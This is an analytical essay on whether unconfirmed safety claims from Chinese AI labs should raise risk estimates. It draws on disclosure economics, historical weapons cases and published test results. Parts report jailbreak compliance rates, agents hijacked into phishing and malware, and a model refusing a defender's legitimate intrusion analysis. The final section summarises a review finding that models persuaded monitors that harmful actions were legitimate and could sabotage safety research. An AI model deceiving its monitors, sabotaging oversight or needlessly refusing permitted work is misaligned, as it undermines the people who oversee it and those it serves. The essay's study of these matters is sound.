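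Premise 2 also has a stronger reading, on which an unconfirmed safety claim leaves the official more worried than if the lab had said nothing. This can happen only if careless labs are more likely than careful ones to make the claim. If 90 percent of careless labs claim to be safe and only 60 percent of careful ones do, hearing the claim raises the estimate to 3.4 percent. Labs with something to hide may make the claim more often, but careful labs also want to reassure people, so anyone relying on the stronger reading needs evidence that careless labs are more likely to make it.

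### What silence gives away

When a lab can publish evidence that outsiders can check, whether it does so should change the estimate of risk. Suppose careful labs publish such evidence 90 percent of the time and careless labs 30 percent of the time, perhaps because some careless labs have one good result. Publication raises the chance that the lab is careful from 50 to 75 percent, which lowers the estimate to 2 percent. Failure to publish lowers that chance to 12.5 percent, which raises the estimate to 4.5 percent.

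Before the official knows which will happen, there is a 60 percent chance of publication and a 40 percent chance of silence. The average of the two later estimates, weighted by those chances, is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 4.5 = 3 percent, the same as the starting estimate. This equality always holds, so if silence would raise the estimate, publication must lower it. An official whose estimate would rise in either case has made a mistake.

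Two papers from 1981 took the reasoning about silence much further. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with a closed box of apples. Buyers can see that the box holds at most 100. The seller may keep quiet but may not lie, because buyers will open the box later and count. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", there must be exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. Every seller with any apples does better by disclosing the true number. Economists call this chain of reasoning *unravelling*.

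Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached a similar result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but cannot misstate them. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is very unfavourable, a stance Milgrom called "extreme skepticism", so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

If this applied to AI labs, silence about safety would be close to an admission of poor safety. But it applies only under strict conditions, including that the statement can be checked at little or no cost. Grossman's contrast between a diamond seller and a doctor shows that many safety claims would fail that test. Anyone can check a diamond's stated weight with a scale, but a doctor's claim that "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" is too vague to verify. "Our models are safe" is much more like the doctor's claim, while a score on a public test of an open-weight model is more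 like the diamond's weight.

Milgrom's buyer can also tell when the salesman is withholding information, so he can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". An outsider can't verify that statement from a lab. If a safety report lists twenty tests, the lab may have run a twenty-first and left it out, and nobody outside would know.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to absorb only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. This seems close to how people should read the benchmark results a lab chooses to publish. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* points out that *Strategic Information Transmission* and the two 1981 papers cover opposite extremes, since people can lie without penalty in the first and cannot lie at all in the other two. Labs mostly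 operate between these extremes, because outsiders would soon catch some false claims and might never catch others.

In real markets, unravelling is often incomplete. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026), a study of how buyers cope with hidden flaws in AI systems, describes voluntary nutrition labelling, which makers of better foods use but makers of worse ones often avoid. It also notes that AI suppliers can publicise good benchmark results while under-reporting safety risks.

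### Why a careful lab might stay silent

Disclosure can also be expensive. *Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 2001) surveys research on what companies choose to reveal, including Verrecchia's own 1983 model. In that model, a manager knows something about the firm's value and publishes it only if the news is good enough to justify the cost of disclosure. Investors know that withheld news is likely to be worse than average, but they can no longer assume it is the worst possible.

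To see how the threshold works, suppose labs' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each lab wants outsiders to think its score is high. Publishing reveals a lab's score but is as bad for the lab as losing 10 points. If labs below some threshold *t* stay silent, outsiders will estimate a silent lab's score as the average of the hidden scores, *t*/2. A lab exactly at the threshold gets *t* − 10 by publishing and *t*/2 by staying silent. These are equal when *t* is 20, so labs scoring above 20 publish, and outsiders estimate a silent lab's score as 10.

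If a lab loses nothing by publishing, the threshold falls to zero and the box-of-apples result holds again. If it loses 30 points, every lab scoring below 60 stays silent, including some that are better than average. If it loses 50 points, no lab publishes, so silence carries no information.

Verrecchia thought the most convincing example of such a cost was the loss of proprietary information. AI labs face that cost, and a lab in a rival state may face a higher one, because a detailed account of its tests could also give a foreign government reasons for new restrictions.

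In the worked example, suppose secrecy means that careful labs publish only 40 percent of the time, while careless labs still publish 30 percent. Silence then raises the estimate only from 3 percent to about 3.15 percent.

The cost of disclosure may also fall as information ages. Zhu, in *Verrecchia (1983)*, a set of lecture slides on the original disclosure model, notes that the threshold for disclosure then falls too, so firms release news they had earlier held back. A lab that won't publish test results for a model released last week may be protecting a commercial lead. That explanation is less plausible if the model is two years old and competitors have overtaken it.

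Investors may also doubt whether the manager has any news to withhold. Verrecchia explains that this doubt works much like a disclosure cost, because silence might mean only that there is nothing to report. Silence is harder to excuse in this way for safety tests, because a lab with no results to publish may not have run the tests, which would itself be careless.

Silence is also weaker evidence when nearly every lab is silent. Suppose careful labs publish 10 percent of the time and careless labs 3 percent. A published result is then strong evidence of care, but silence moves the estimate only to about 3.1 percent. SemiAnalysis found that leading Chinese companies rarely disclose safety results. If even the careful ones seldom publish, a missing report is only weak evidence that a company is careless.

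### Where the estimate starts

So far the official has assumed even odds that the rival lab is careful. Suppose the official thinks a lab at home has an 80 percent chance of being careful. The official would then estimate the risk at 1.8 percent for that lab and 3 percent for the rival before either has published anything, even if the two labs follow identical procedures.

The table gives the estimates for each set of invented numbers.

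| Lab | Starting chance that it is careful | How often careful and careless labs publish | Estimate before any news | After publication | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival, disclosure expected | 50% | 90% and 30% | 3% | 2% | 4.5% |
| Rival, disclosure costly | 50% | 40% and 30% | 3% | 2.7% | 3.15% |
| Rival, disclosure rare | 50% | 10% and 3% | 3% | 1.9% | 3.1% |
| Home, disclosure expected | 80% | 90% and 30% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 3.5% |

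The official's risk estimate for the home lab starts much lower than for a rival, but it rises to 3.5 percent if the home lab stays silent when careful labs would normally publish. That is higher than the estimate for a rival that has published good evidence, and even higher than for a rival about which the official has heard nothing.

Lack of confirmation alone does not raise the estimate in any of these cases. The estimate rises when the lab is silent although the official had reason to expect disclosure, and it starts high when the official already has a low opinion of the lab. People who say that an unverifiable Chinese claim makes them more worried may be reporting that low opinion. It could be well founded, if it rests on the lab's record or the laws it works under, or it could reflect little more than unfamiliarity. The official needs evidence for that opinion other than the missing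 confirmation, to avoid counting the same doubt twice.

### Planning for the worst case

A cautious official may object that 3 percent is a made-up number. Nobody knows that the lab has a 50 percent chance of being careful, and a government responsible for people's lives might reasonably plan for something worse than its best guess.

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) discusses situations in which reasonable people deliberately depart from the usual rules of expected utility, under which a person weighs each outcome by its probability. In its best-known example, one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people prefer to draw from the first urn whether the prize is for drawing red or for drawing black. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains both choices, because it would have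 to be less than half in the first case and more than half in the second.

*Maxmin expected utility* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) gives a precise rule for this kind of caution. The decision-maker keeps a set of probabilities instead of picking one, and works out the expected utility of each possible action under every probability in the set. They then choose the action whose lowest expected utility is highest.

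Suppose the official thinks the chance that the rival lab is careful could be anything from 20 to 80 percent. The middle of the range still gives a 3 percent risk, but the worst case gives 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.2 percent. If inspections narrowed the range to 45 to 55 percent, the middle would stay at 3 percent and the worst case would fall to 3.2 percent.

This is probably the best defence of premise 2. Lack of confirmation matters directly to an official who follows the rule, because it keeps the range wide. Two labs with the same best estimate can deserve different treatment if the official knows much more about one of them.

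The defence has limits. The 4.2 percent is a planning figure, and the official would be wrong to report it as the likely risk. It also depends heavily on who picks the range. Someone whose range includes certainty that the lab is careless will plan for 5 percent unless the lab publishes proof. The rule also applies to every available action, including denying compute, which could at worst set off preventive action or a less careful race. An official who knows little about the labs at home should use a wide range for them as well.

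### Why a rival would mislead

Another reply is that a rival, unlike an ordinary stranger, has reasons to deceive. In his classic 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon asks why states fight when a settlement would leave both of them better off. He argues that missing information can't be the whole answer, because states could tell each other what they know. Something must stop them, and much of the reason is that states gain by misrepresenting themselves. To win concessions, they may exaggerate their strength or resolve. They may also conceal their strength, because revealing it would make them vulnerable or make them look like the aggressor.

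A rival-state lab might similarly exaggerate its safety work to avoid restrictions and reassure customers, and understate what its best model can do so it doesn't alarm a rival government.

But Fearon's model supports a weaker conclusion than people often draw from it. A state loses nothing by announcing which interests it would fight over. If the other state gave way to tough announcements, every state would make one, whether it meant to fight or not. The other state therefore learns nothing from the announcement and acts as it would have without it. Likewise, a lab's incentive to mislead is a reason for the official to ignore its reassuring claim and go back to 3 percent. To go higher, the official needs further evidence about the lab.

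Fearon also explains that states are more likely to be believed when they back an announcement with a sacrifice or a risk, for example by mobilising troops, signing an alliance treaty or staking their reputation with voters at home. Moonshot's decision to weaken K3.1 Pro's hacking ability could be a signal of this sort, because a careless competitor might not want to give up performance for safety. But the signal works only if outsiders can confirm that Moonshot gave up performance, and only Moonshot has the stronger version.

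Better information would also leave some of the rivalry in place. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligent AI and puts more weight on a separate problem: states can't reliably commit to keeping an agreement.

### Labs that nobody watches

The worked example assumes that the lab's level of care is fixed and that the official is trying to guess it. But a lab chooses how careful to be, and might choose differently if it knows that nobody can check.

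Economists distinguish adverse selection, which concerns hidden information about what type of party someone is dealing with, from moral hazard, which concerns hidden action once the dealing has begun (*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, 2026). The paper summarises a 1982 model by the economist Bengt Holmström, in which team members share what they produce but each bears the burden of their own effort alone. Members stop working too early because each receives only part of the benefit. When effort is hidden, no way of dividing the output generally fixes this, so the team needs monitoring, penalties or some other outside mechanism.

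Safety work can have the same structure. A testing programme might cost a lab $10 million and prevent $50 million of expected harm, nine-tenths of it to other people. The lab would then be spending $10 million to save itself $5 million, so it would have a financial reason to skip the programme. Customers or regulators who could see whether the lab had run the programme might reward it for doing so or punish it for not doing so. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that companies have an incentive to under-invest in safety when consumers can't find out how safe a product is. It adds that a company should see more value in responsible development if it plans far enough ahead and deals repeatedly with customers and regulators who demand safety.

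A clean record is a poor substitute for watching what the lab does. In the worked example, a year without a catastrophe raises the chance that the lab is careful from 50 to only 51 percent, because most careless labs also get through a year without one. After ten such years, the chance is only about 60 percent.

So secrecy can raise actual risk as well as perceived risk. Suppose that without checks, the chance that a lab takes care falls from 50 to 30 percent. The risk is then 3.8 percent, and an official who allows for this is right to raise the estimate above 3 percent. This is the only one of the three replies in which the lack of checking changes what the lab does.

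But a lab's incentives depend on whether the people who can reward or punish it, such as its own government, customers and investors, can check its claims. A Chinese regulator may see records that American officials never will, and a lab that expects that regulator to inspect it has a reason to be careful even if American officials can't verify what it says. An American lab that no regulator inspects has the same temptation to cut corners as an uninspected Chinese one.

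Mutual ignorance can also make governments less cautious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that countries may face a trade-off between advancing their own AI and adopting safety measures that slow it down, particularly if they believe other countries aren't adopting comparable measures. An official who assumes the worst about a foreign lab may then help loosen the rules at home, which would raise the actual risk there even if the foreign lab had been careful.

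### Iraq and the Soviet Union

Governments have made serious mistakes in both directions when they could not confirm a rival's account of its weapons.

Iraq insisted in 2002 that it no longer had chemical or biological weapons. United Nations inspectors returned that November, carried out several hundred inspections before the American-led invasion in March 2003, and found no stockpiles. But Iraq could not fully account for the anthrax and nerve agent it had once made, and American and British leaders treated the gaps in its records as a sign of hidden weapons. Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, had said in the summer of 2002 that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched for the weapons, found no militarily significant stockpiles. Iraq had destroyed most of its old stockpiles in 1991 but had not kept good enough records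 to prove it.

Rumsfeld's saying is wrong if the search had a reasonable chance of succeeding. To use invented numbers again, suppose somebody was 90 percent sure the weapons existed and thought each round of inspections had an even chance of finding them if they did. One round that found nothing should have lowered that person's estimate to about 82 percent, and three independent rounds that found nothing should have lowered it to about 53 percent. Inspections alone might not have reassured a government that began so sure, but each failure to find anything should have lowered its estimate.

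The Soviet Union misled outsiders in the opposite direction. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built up a huge programme to make the weapons the treaty banned. In April 1979 anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the city, but the treaty gave nobody the right to inspect it.

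The Soviet government would have blamed the meat whether the meat was the cause or it was hiding a weapons laboratory, so the explanation alone should have reassured nobody. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented medical evidence for it in the United States, and some American scientists found it plausible. The evidence made this more than an unsupported claim, but the Soviet side had chosen what to show, as Milgrom's salesman would.

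These cases don't show which mistake is more common, because people remember them for the size of the mistakes. They differ in what outsiders could have learned at the time. In Iraq, inspectors were producing evidence on the ground, and the governments that went to war gave it too little weight. In the Soviet case, outsiders had very little evidence until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the programme, defected to Britain and described it. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson later showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory.

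## What is known about safety practice in Chinese labs

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026), an essay on competition with China, argues that growing concern about AI risk among Chinese researchers has not led to safety practices matching those of American labs. As evidence, it reports that as of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) risks. It also reports that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models, and that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse CBRN-related requests far more often than American frontier models did.

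The count of labs covers publication, and the results on refusals cover how models behave when tested. Neither directly shows what staff do inside a lab. Chinese companies' promises and their government's rules don't show this either, because they describe only what staff ought to do. An official who confuses these kinds of evidence can easily treat a lack of information about a lab as evidence against it.

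### What the labs publish

An outsider could repeat the 3-of-13 count with only the list of labs and a definition of a safety evaluation, by looking for what each lab has published. Most readers get the figure from Anthropic, which competes with these labs, but a separate count also found that safety reports are rare. According to Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, a Bloomberg column from December 1, that count found a safety report from the developer for only 3.6 percent of 857 model releases, or about 31.

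Anthropic's count includes any lab that has published at least one set of results, even if it released many other models without any. The other count covers every release, so a company scores poorly if it writes one careful report and then releases twenty variants of the same model. Neither count measures how many labs run safety tests.

Evidence about what labs publish is easily mistaken for evidence about what they test. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August 2026 article by a former State Department official, says that American developers conduct rigorous evaluations and publish extensive documentation, and that Chinese developers do neither. The counts broadly support the claim about publication, but supporting the claim about testing would require evidence from inside the labs.

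Z.ai, the Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, left a typical gap in its reported results for GLM-5.2, a model whose weights it released on June 16, 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) presents the American government's own results alongside the developer's. Z.ai had reported coding benchmark results, but none on cyber capabilities, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker diverts a model from its user's task.

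CAISI could check the results Z.ai did report, and it reproduced the company's scores on two science and mathematics benchmarks. Z.ai had also placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but the model scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a software-engineering benchmark that CAISI wrote itself so that no developer could have trained on the answers. This mix of accurate claims and one that looked generous is about what one would expect from a company's launch announcement in any country.

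Chinese companies published more about their safety work in the autumn of 2026. According to Thorbecke, Tencent released an 81-page system card, a document describing a model's tests and risks, for its Hy4 model. The card included independent third-party evaluations of frontier risks, which no major Chinese AI company had published before. DeepSeek paid outside assessors to find out whether its V4 Pro model could escape human control. Z.ai conducted security reviews before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in stages, and Alibaba announced new guardrails for its latest flagship model while keeping a more powerful version closed. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI, also reported a new safety department at ByteDance in October.

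Outsiders can confirm some of this. Tencent's card is the strongest evidence because outsiders did part of the testing, although its value depends on how much access they had and whether they could publish unfavorable results. Z.ai's security reviews rest on the company's word unless it publishes them. Outsiders can see that Alibaba kept a model closed, but not why. The reason may have been caution or money. Anthropic's essay noted that Chinese labs seemed to be keeping their best models proprietary and that investors had raised concerns about how open-weight models earn revenue.

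These disclosures also make the older figures out of date, since Anthropic's count covers 2025 and the count of releases stops at September 15, 2026. Thorbecke thinks safety is becoming harder for China's AI industry to treat as a side issue, partly because of pressure from officials at home, but says the recent trend will "probably not" be enough. A handful of announcements over a few weeks can't yet show whether the labs will publish regularly.

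### What outside tests found

CAISI published the 94 percent figure on September 30, 2025. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the announcement from its parent body, NIST, says the evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. R1-0528 was the most secure of the DeepSeek models, so 94 percent is DeepSeek's best result on this test. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times more likely, on average, than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from a user's task. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

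CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, so it isn't neutral, and its announcement quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying that the report makes clear "American AI dominates". But TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that the testers ran the weights locally rather than using the company's own service. Anyone who distrusts CAISI can download the same weights and test them. An outside tester couldn't repeat the evaluation exactly, because some of the benchmarks are private, but a gap as large as 94 to 8 should show up on any reasonable set of requests.

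A newer DeepSeek model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did no better in independent testing. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) reported in *Security Stress Test* that low-skill attackers got past its safeguards at least 98 percent of the time in every area tested.

CAISI's July 2026 results for GLM-5.2 were more mixed. The testers gave the model 30 requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, such as writing code for an attack. They then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks and kept the one that worked best on that model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests with or without that jailbreak, which tended to make its answers less detailed. Each of the 30 requests accounts for more than three percentage points of the result, so small differences between models on this test mean little.

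GLM-5.2 behaved differently when nobody stated a bad purpose. It never refused any of the ten tasks that involved building a working exploit for a known software flaw. CAISI concluded that the safeguards do not fully prevent help with offensive hacking when the request isn't overtly malicious. On sensitive biology questions, the model answered less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. That test measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct.

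GLM-5.2 also resisted every public hijacking attack CAISI tried. It held out longer than other open-weight models against attacks designed for it, though not as long as closed American models. The 94 percent figure is therefore specific to DeepSeek. Applying it to all Chinese labs would have been wrong for Z.ai's model on hacking requests and roughly right on biology.

In the joint British and American test of Kimi K3, published on July 23, 2026, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive cyber operations. However, UK AISI and CAISI called the evaluation preliminary and ran only a selection of cyber tests. They also turned off the outer safeguards on the American models to measure their full capabilities, so the assessment contains no American refusal rate to compare with Kimi K3's.

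There is less evidence on Kimi K2.5. Anthropic's essay cites an independent assessment from April 2026, in which the model let through requests about CBRN weapons at a "far higher" rate than its American competitors did. The direction of this difference is consistent with CAISI's biology results for other Chinese models. The essay does not give the rates, so "far higher" could mean 10 percent compared with 2, or 90 percent compared with 10, which would justify very different levels of concern.

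### What a refusal rate measures

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and tested the model on its own servers. It tested the American models through cloud services, with the filters that the public gets, so the comparison includes the American companies' filters but not any filters Z.ai uses. CAISI warned that tests of Z.ai's own service might give different results, especially for safeguards.

The test seems fair as a measure of how much help a criminal could get, because a criminal can also download GLM-5.2 and run it without filters. But it may understate how hard Z.ai works on safety, because it leaves out any filters Z.ai runs on its own service. The DeepSeek study has a similar problem, though the American models in it included gpt-oss, which is open-weight, so differences in how models reach their users may not explain the whole gap.

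A high refusal rate would also be less reassuring for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because users can strip out the safeguards. For that reason, CAISI described its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. The model's capability therefore matters more than how often it refuses. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall capability to a model OpenAI had released six months earlier. Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network with no active defenders in one of ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. These results suggest that weak safeguards on Chinese models did limited extra damage in the summer of 2026, but a lag of some months is not much protection if capabilities keep rising.

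Refusals can also hinder defenders. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) describes how Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, asked a closed American model to help analyse an intrusion into its systems. The model refused because its guardrails treated the request as attempted hacking. Hugging Face then did the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. A model that helps with every exploit task is useful to both defenders and attackers, and a refusal rate on those tasks doesn't distinguish between the two.

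Outsiders know less about Chinese models than they could, partly because of what Western governments have chosen to test and publish. Those governments could have done more of both without anyone in China agreeing to it. The former State Department official writes that CAISI tested DeepSeek's original R1 model within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. UK AISI, founded in 2023, did not publish a standalone assessment of a Chinese model until Kimi K3. By December 2026, Z.ai and Moonshot had replaced the models in CAISI's summer reports with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

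### What Chinese testers found

Testers inside China have found some of the same weaknesses, which makes the American results harder to dismiss as propaganda. In July 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, released evaluations of 15 models from three companies, including DeepSeek. The evaluations identified high safety and security risks, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank had tested coding models and found most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. A Chinese state body has little reason to exaggerate the faults of Chinese products, so its criticism deserves more weight than the same criticism from a rival government.

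However, CAICT anonymised most of its results. The testers know which company's model did badly, and the companies and the ministry may know too, but readers abroad can't tell. Chinese labs may therefore be under more scrutiny than anyone abroad can confirm. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reported that CAICT overhauled its benchmark in February 2026, giving much more attention to frontier risks. Foreigners will learn about particular labs from the new benchmark only if CAICT names them.

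Other Chinese testers publish more openly. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory evaluated frontier models from China and elsewhere across seven areas of risk. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, called this a significant step forward and noted the laboratory's use of Inspect, evaluation software from UK AISI, but still thought Chinese work of this kind far less mature than its American and British counterparts. The laboratory acknowledged in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) that one-off tests miss what someone might achieve with an AI model's help over a long period. Thorbecke reported that a Shanghai safety lab with ties to Fudan University had more recently tested five leading open-weight models and found that the basic building blocks of losing human control were already appearing.

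Concordia AI runs a platform that tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which announced the platform's first report, cited the lack of standardisation and independent verification in developers' self-assessments as one reason for the monitoring. People in Washington make the same complaint. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety had stagnated, and in August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold. Both findings cover the industry as a whole, so they don't show how Chinese labs in particular are doing. Concordia AI also writes risk frameworks with Z.ai and Shanghai AI Laboratory, which probably gives it a better view of how those organisations work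 but makes it less independent when it assesses them.

### What the labs have promised and what the state requires

The Chinese industry's safety pledge of December 2024 had 17 signatories. Elmgren and colleagues write that it closely mirrors the commitments developers from several countries made at a summit in Seoul earlier that year. They report that, as of October 2025, none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though compliance elsewhere was also patchy. They also note that DeepSeek was not among the Chinese companies that reaffirmed the domestic pledge in 2025.

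A reader commenting beneath the article called it "highly misleading". The reader said that the supposed second round was only a plan for follow-up work, and that DeepSeek and other major companies had already disclosed in July 2025 how they were carrying out the original commitments. If that is right, DeepSeek's absence means little. But the disclosures would still be the companies' own accounts of their conduct, and neither side in the dispute offers a way to check them.

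In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI published guidelines for releasing open-weight models, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026). The framework distinguishes red lines, which are unacceptable outcomes, from yellow lines, which are early warnings that call for stronger safety measures. To judge how close a model is to a line, a developer considers where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it would enable them to do, and how well society could cope. Because a developer can't monitor or recall a model once its weights are public, the framework calls for more conservative triggers in tests before release. It leaves out ways that open release might worsen loss-of-control risk, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that it does.

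That document is sensible and public, but it doesn't show whether Z.ai would hold back a model that crosses a line. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which assesses AI companies' safety efforts, criticized the newer frameworks from five American companies as weakly enforceable because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to make decisions. A Chinese framework has to meet the same tests. The index's graders can also assess only what they can see, so a bad grade may mean that a company is careless or only that it is secretive.

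State rules could give stronger assurance, because a regulator can demand records that a company would not publish. The table shows what the main Chinese measures require and how much of it a foreigner could confirm.

| Measure | What it asks for | What an outsider could confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Screening before public release | The developer must show the internet regulator that its model passes content controls | Whether the released model censors itself, but not what the regulator saw |
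| AI Safety Governance Framework | Official guidance on risks and ways to reduce them, with loss of control added in September 2026 | The text, but not whether labs follow it |
| Revised Cybersecurity Law | The state will improve risk monitoring, evaluation and oversight | The text, which puts no new duties on developers |
| Planned AI legislation | Rules for the whole life cycle of AI | Nothing until there is a law |

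The screening is the clearest legal requirement on developers, and it covers foreign models as well as Chinese ones. It also seems to achieve its purpose. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a 2025 model from Moonshot, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. So Chinese labs can evidently train a model to hold back on subjects their government cares about. Training a model to resist a determined attacker is harder than training it to avoid political questions, but the contrast suggests that safeguards on hacking and biology are weak partly because there is less demand for them.

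That demand may be growing. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the 2025 second version of the governance framework covered catastrophic risks and open-source models more fully than the first. According to the same paper, China would need highly effective evaluations to make frontier AI safer without heavy-handed regulation. The revised Cybersecurity Law does little to bring them about. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* described the law's article on AI as mainly a policy signal, with no new binding obligations for developers.

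The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 as a counterpart to the British and American institutes, doesn't fill the gap either. Elmgren and colleagues reported that it had no dedicated staff or budget and served mainly as China's voice in international discussions. CAICT would be better placed to vouch for a lab's tests to American officials, if it were willing to put names to its results.

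### From the model back to the lab

The test results give Americans a good reason to worry about some Chinese models, particularly DeepSeek's. The 94 percent figure is also evidence against the claim that nobody can know what Chinese labs are doing, because outsiders produced it by testing the models.

The 94 percent figure is weaker evidence about the people who built the model, because any of three explanations would produce it. DeepSeek may never have tested how R1-0528 responds to jailbreaks, or it may have tested and released the model anyway. Either would be careless. Alternatively, its staff may have decided that strong refusals weren't worth much effort in an open-weight model, because anyone can remove them, and that the model wasn't capable enough to be very dangerous without them. That could be reasonable, if the lab had measured the dangerous capabilities before release and would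 have held the model back had they been too high.

An open-weight lab makes its most important safety decision before it releases the weights, when outsiders can see least. After the release, outsiders can measure the model's capabilities as well as the lab can, but nobody can recall the model. Staged release gives them a chance to act earlier. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16 and published the weights on July 27, and UK AISI and CAISI reported their results between those dates. An outside test in that gap could change the decision to release the weights if the lab agreed in advance to wait for the result and to act on a bad one.

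Almost nothing is publicly known about models that Chinese labs don't release at all, such as the version of K3.1 Pro without Moonshot's precautions. Outsiders know as much as they do about refusals because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have been releasing their models' weights. If Chinese labs keep their best models closed, as Alibaba has done, foreign testers will lose their best source of evidence, even if the labs do so for safety reasons.

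## Whether American labs' safety claims are easier to check

Outsiders cannot test every American model either. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a newsletter commentary on a document Anthropic published in August 2026, Mowshowitz noted that the company's strongest model was for internal use only. Premise 3 depends on whether outsiders have better ways to find out what American labs are doing. Otherwise, if hidden models and unconfirmed assurances justify suspicion of Chinese labs, they justify some suspicion of American ones too.

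### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's assurances about its own models make a good test, because outsiders have examined them unusually closely. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. The argument is a chain of claims, which run roughly as follows:

- The models probably lack strong covert capabilities, the skills needed to do harm without anyone noticing.
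- The misalignment Anthropic already knows about should do little harm.
- Severe misalignment that runs through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to exist without Anthropic knowing about it.
- Hidden misalignment that appears only in particular situations should also do little harm.
- If some of this turns out to be wrong, monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage.

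On October 20, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers called their work "relatively lightweight" and said they had relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any part of the review. It cut nothing, and the reviewers said its feedback changed none of their conclusions. A year earlier, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic had also supplied internal documents, written answers and interviews. Anthropic decided how much access to give, and the amount differed between the two reviews.

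According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), METR tentatively agreed that the risk was low as of July 15, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training. METR thought Anthropic's benchmark for covert capabilities was a poor guide to whether a model could get past the company's internal monitoring. For example, the benchmark missed cases in which a model persuades the monitor that a harmful action is legitimate, which models have since done in real incidents. Some incidents also fitted the description of hidden, situation-dependent misalignment, which Anthropic had argued was unlikely. METR thought this cast doubt on Anthropic's whole argument.

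The internal version also contained examples of worrying behaviour and of the monitoring's response, which Anthropic had removed from the public version. After reading them, METR concluded that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. It also thought models were more likely to sabotage safety research in two of the ways Anthropic had considered. It urged Anthropic to publish four of the redacted items and to have people try to defeat the whole monitoring system.

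METR found that Anthropic's report fell well short of ruling out misalignment. It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably detect a higher risk if there were one. This is probably the most damaging criticism, because if Anthropic would have written much the same report about a more dangerous model, reading it should barely change anyone's estimate of the risk. METR's agreement rested mostly on evidence about capabilities, some of which outsiders can gather themselves by testing released models.

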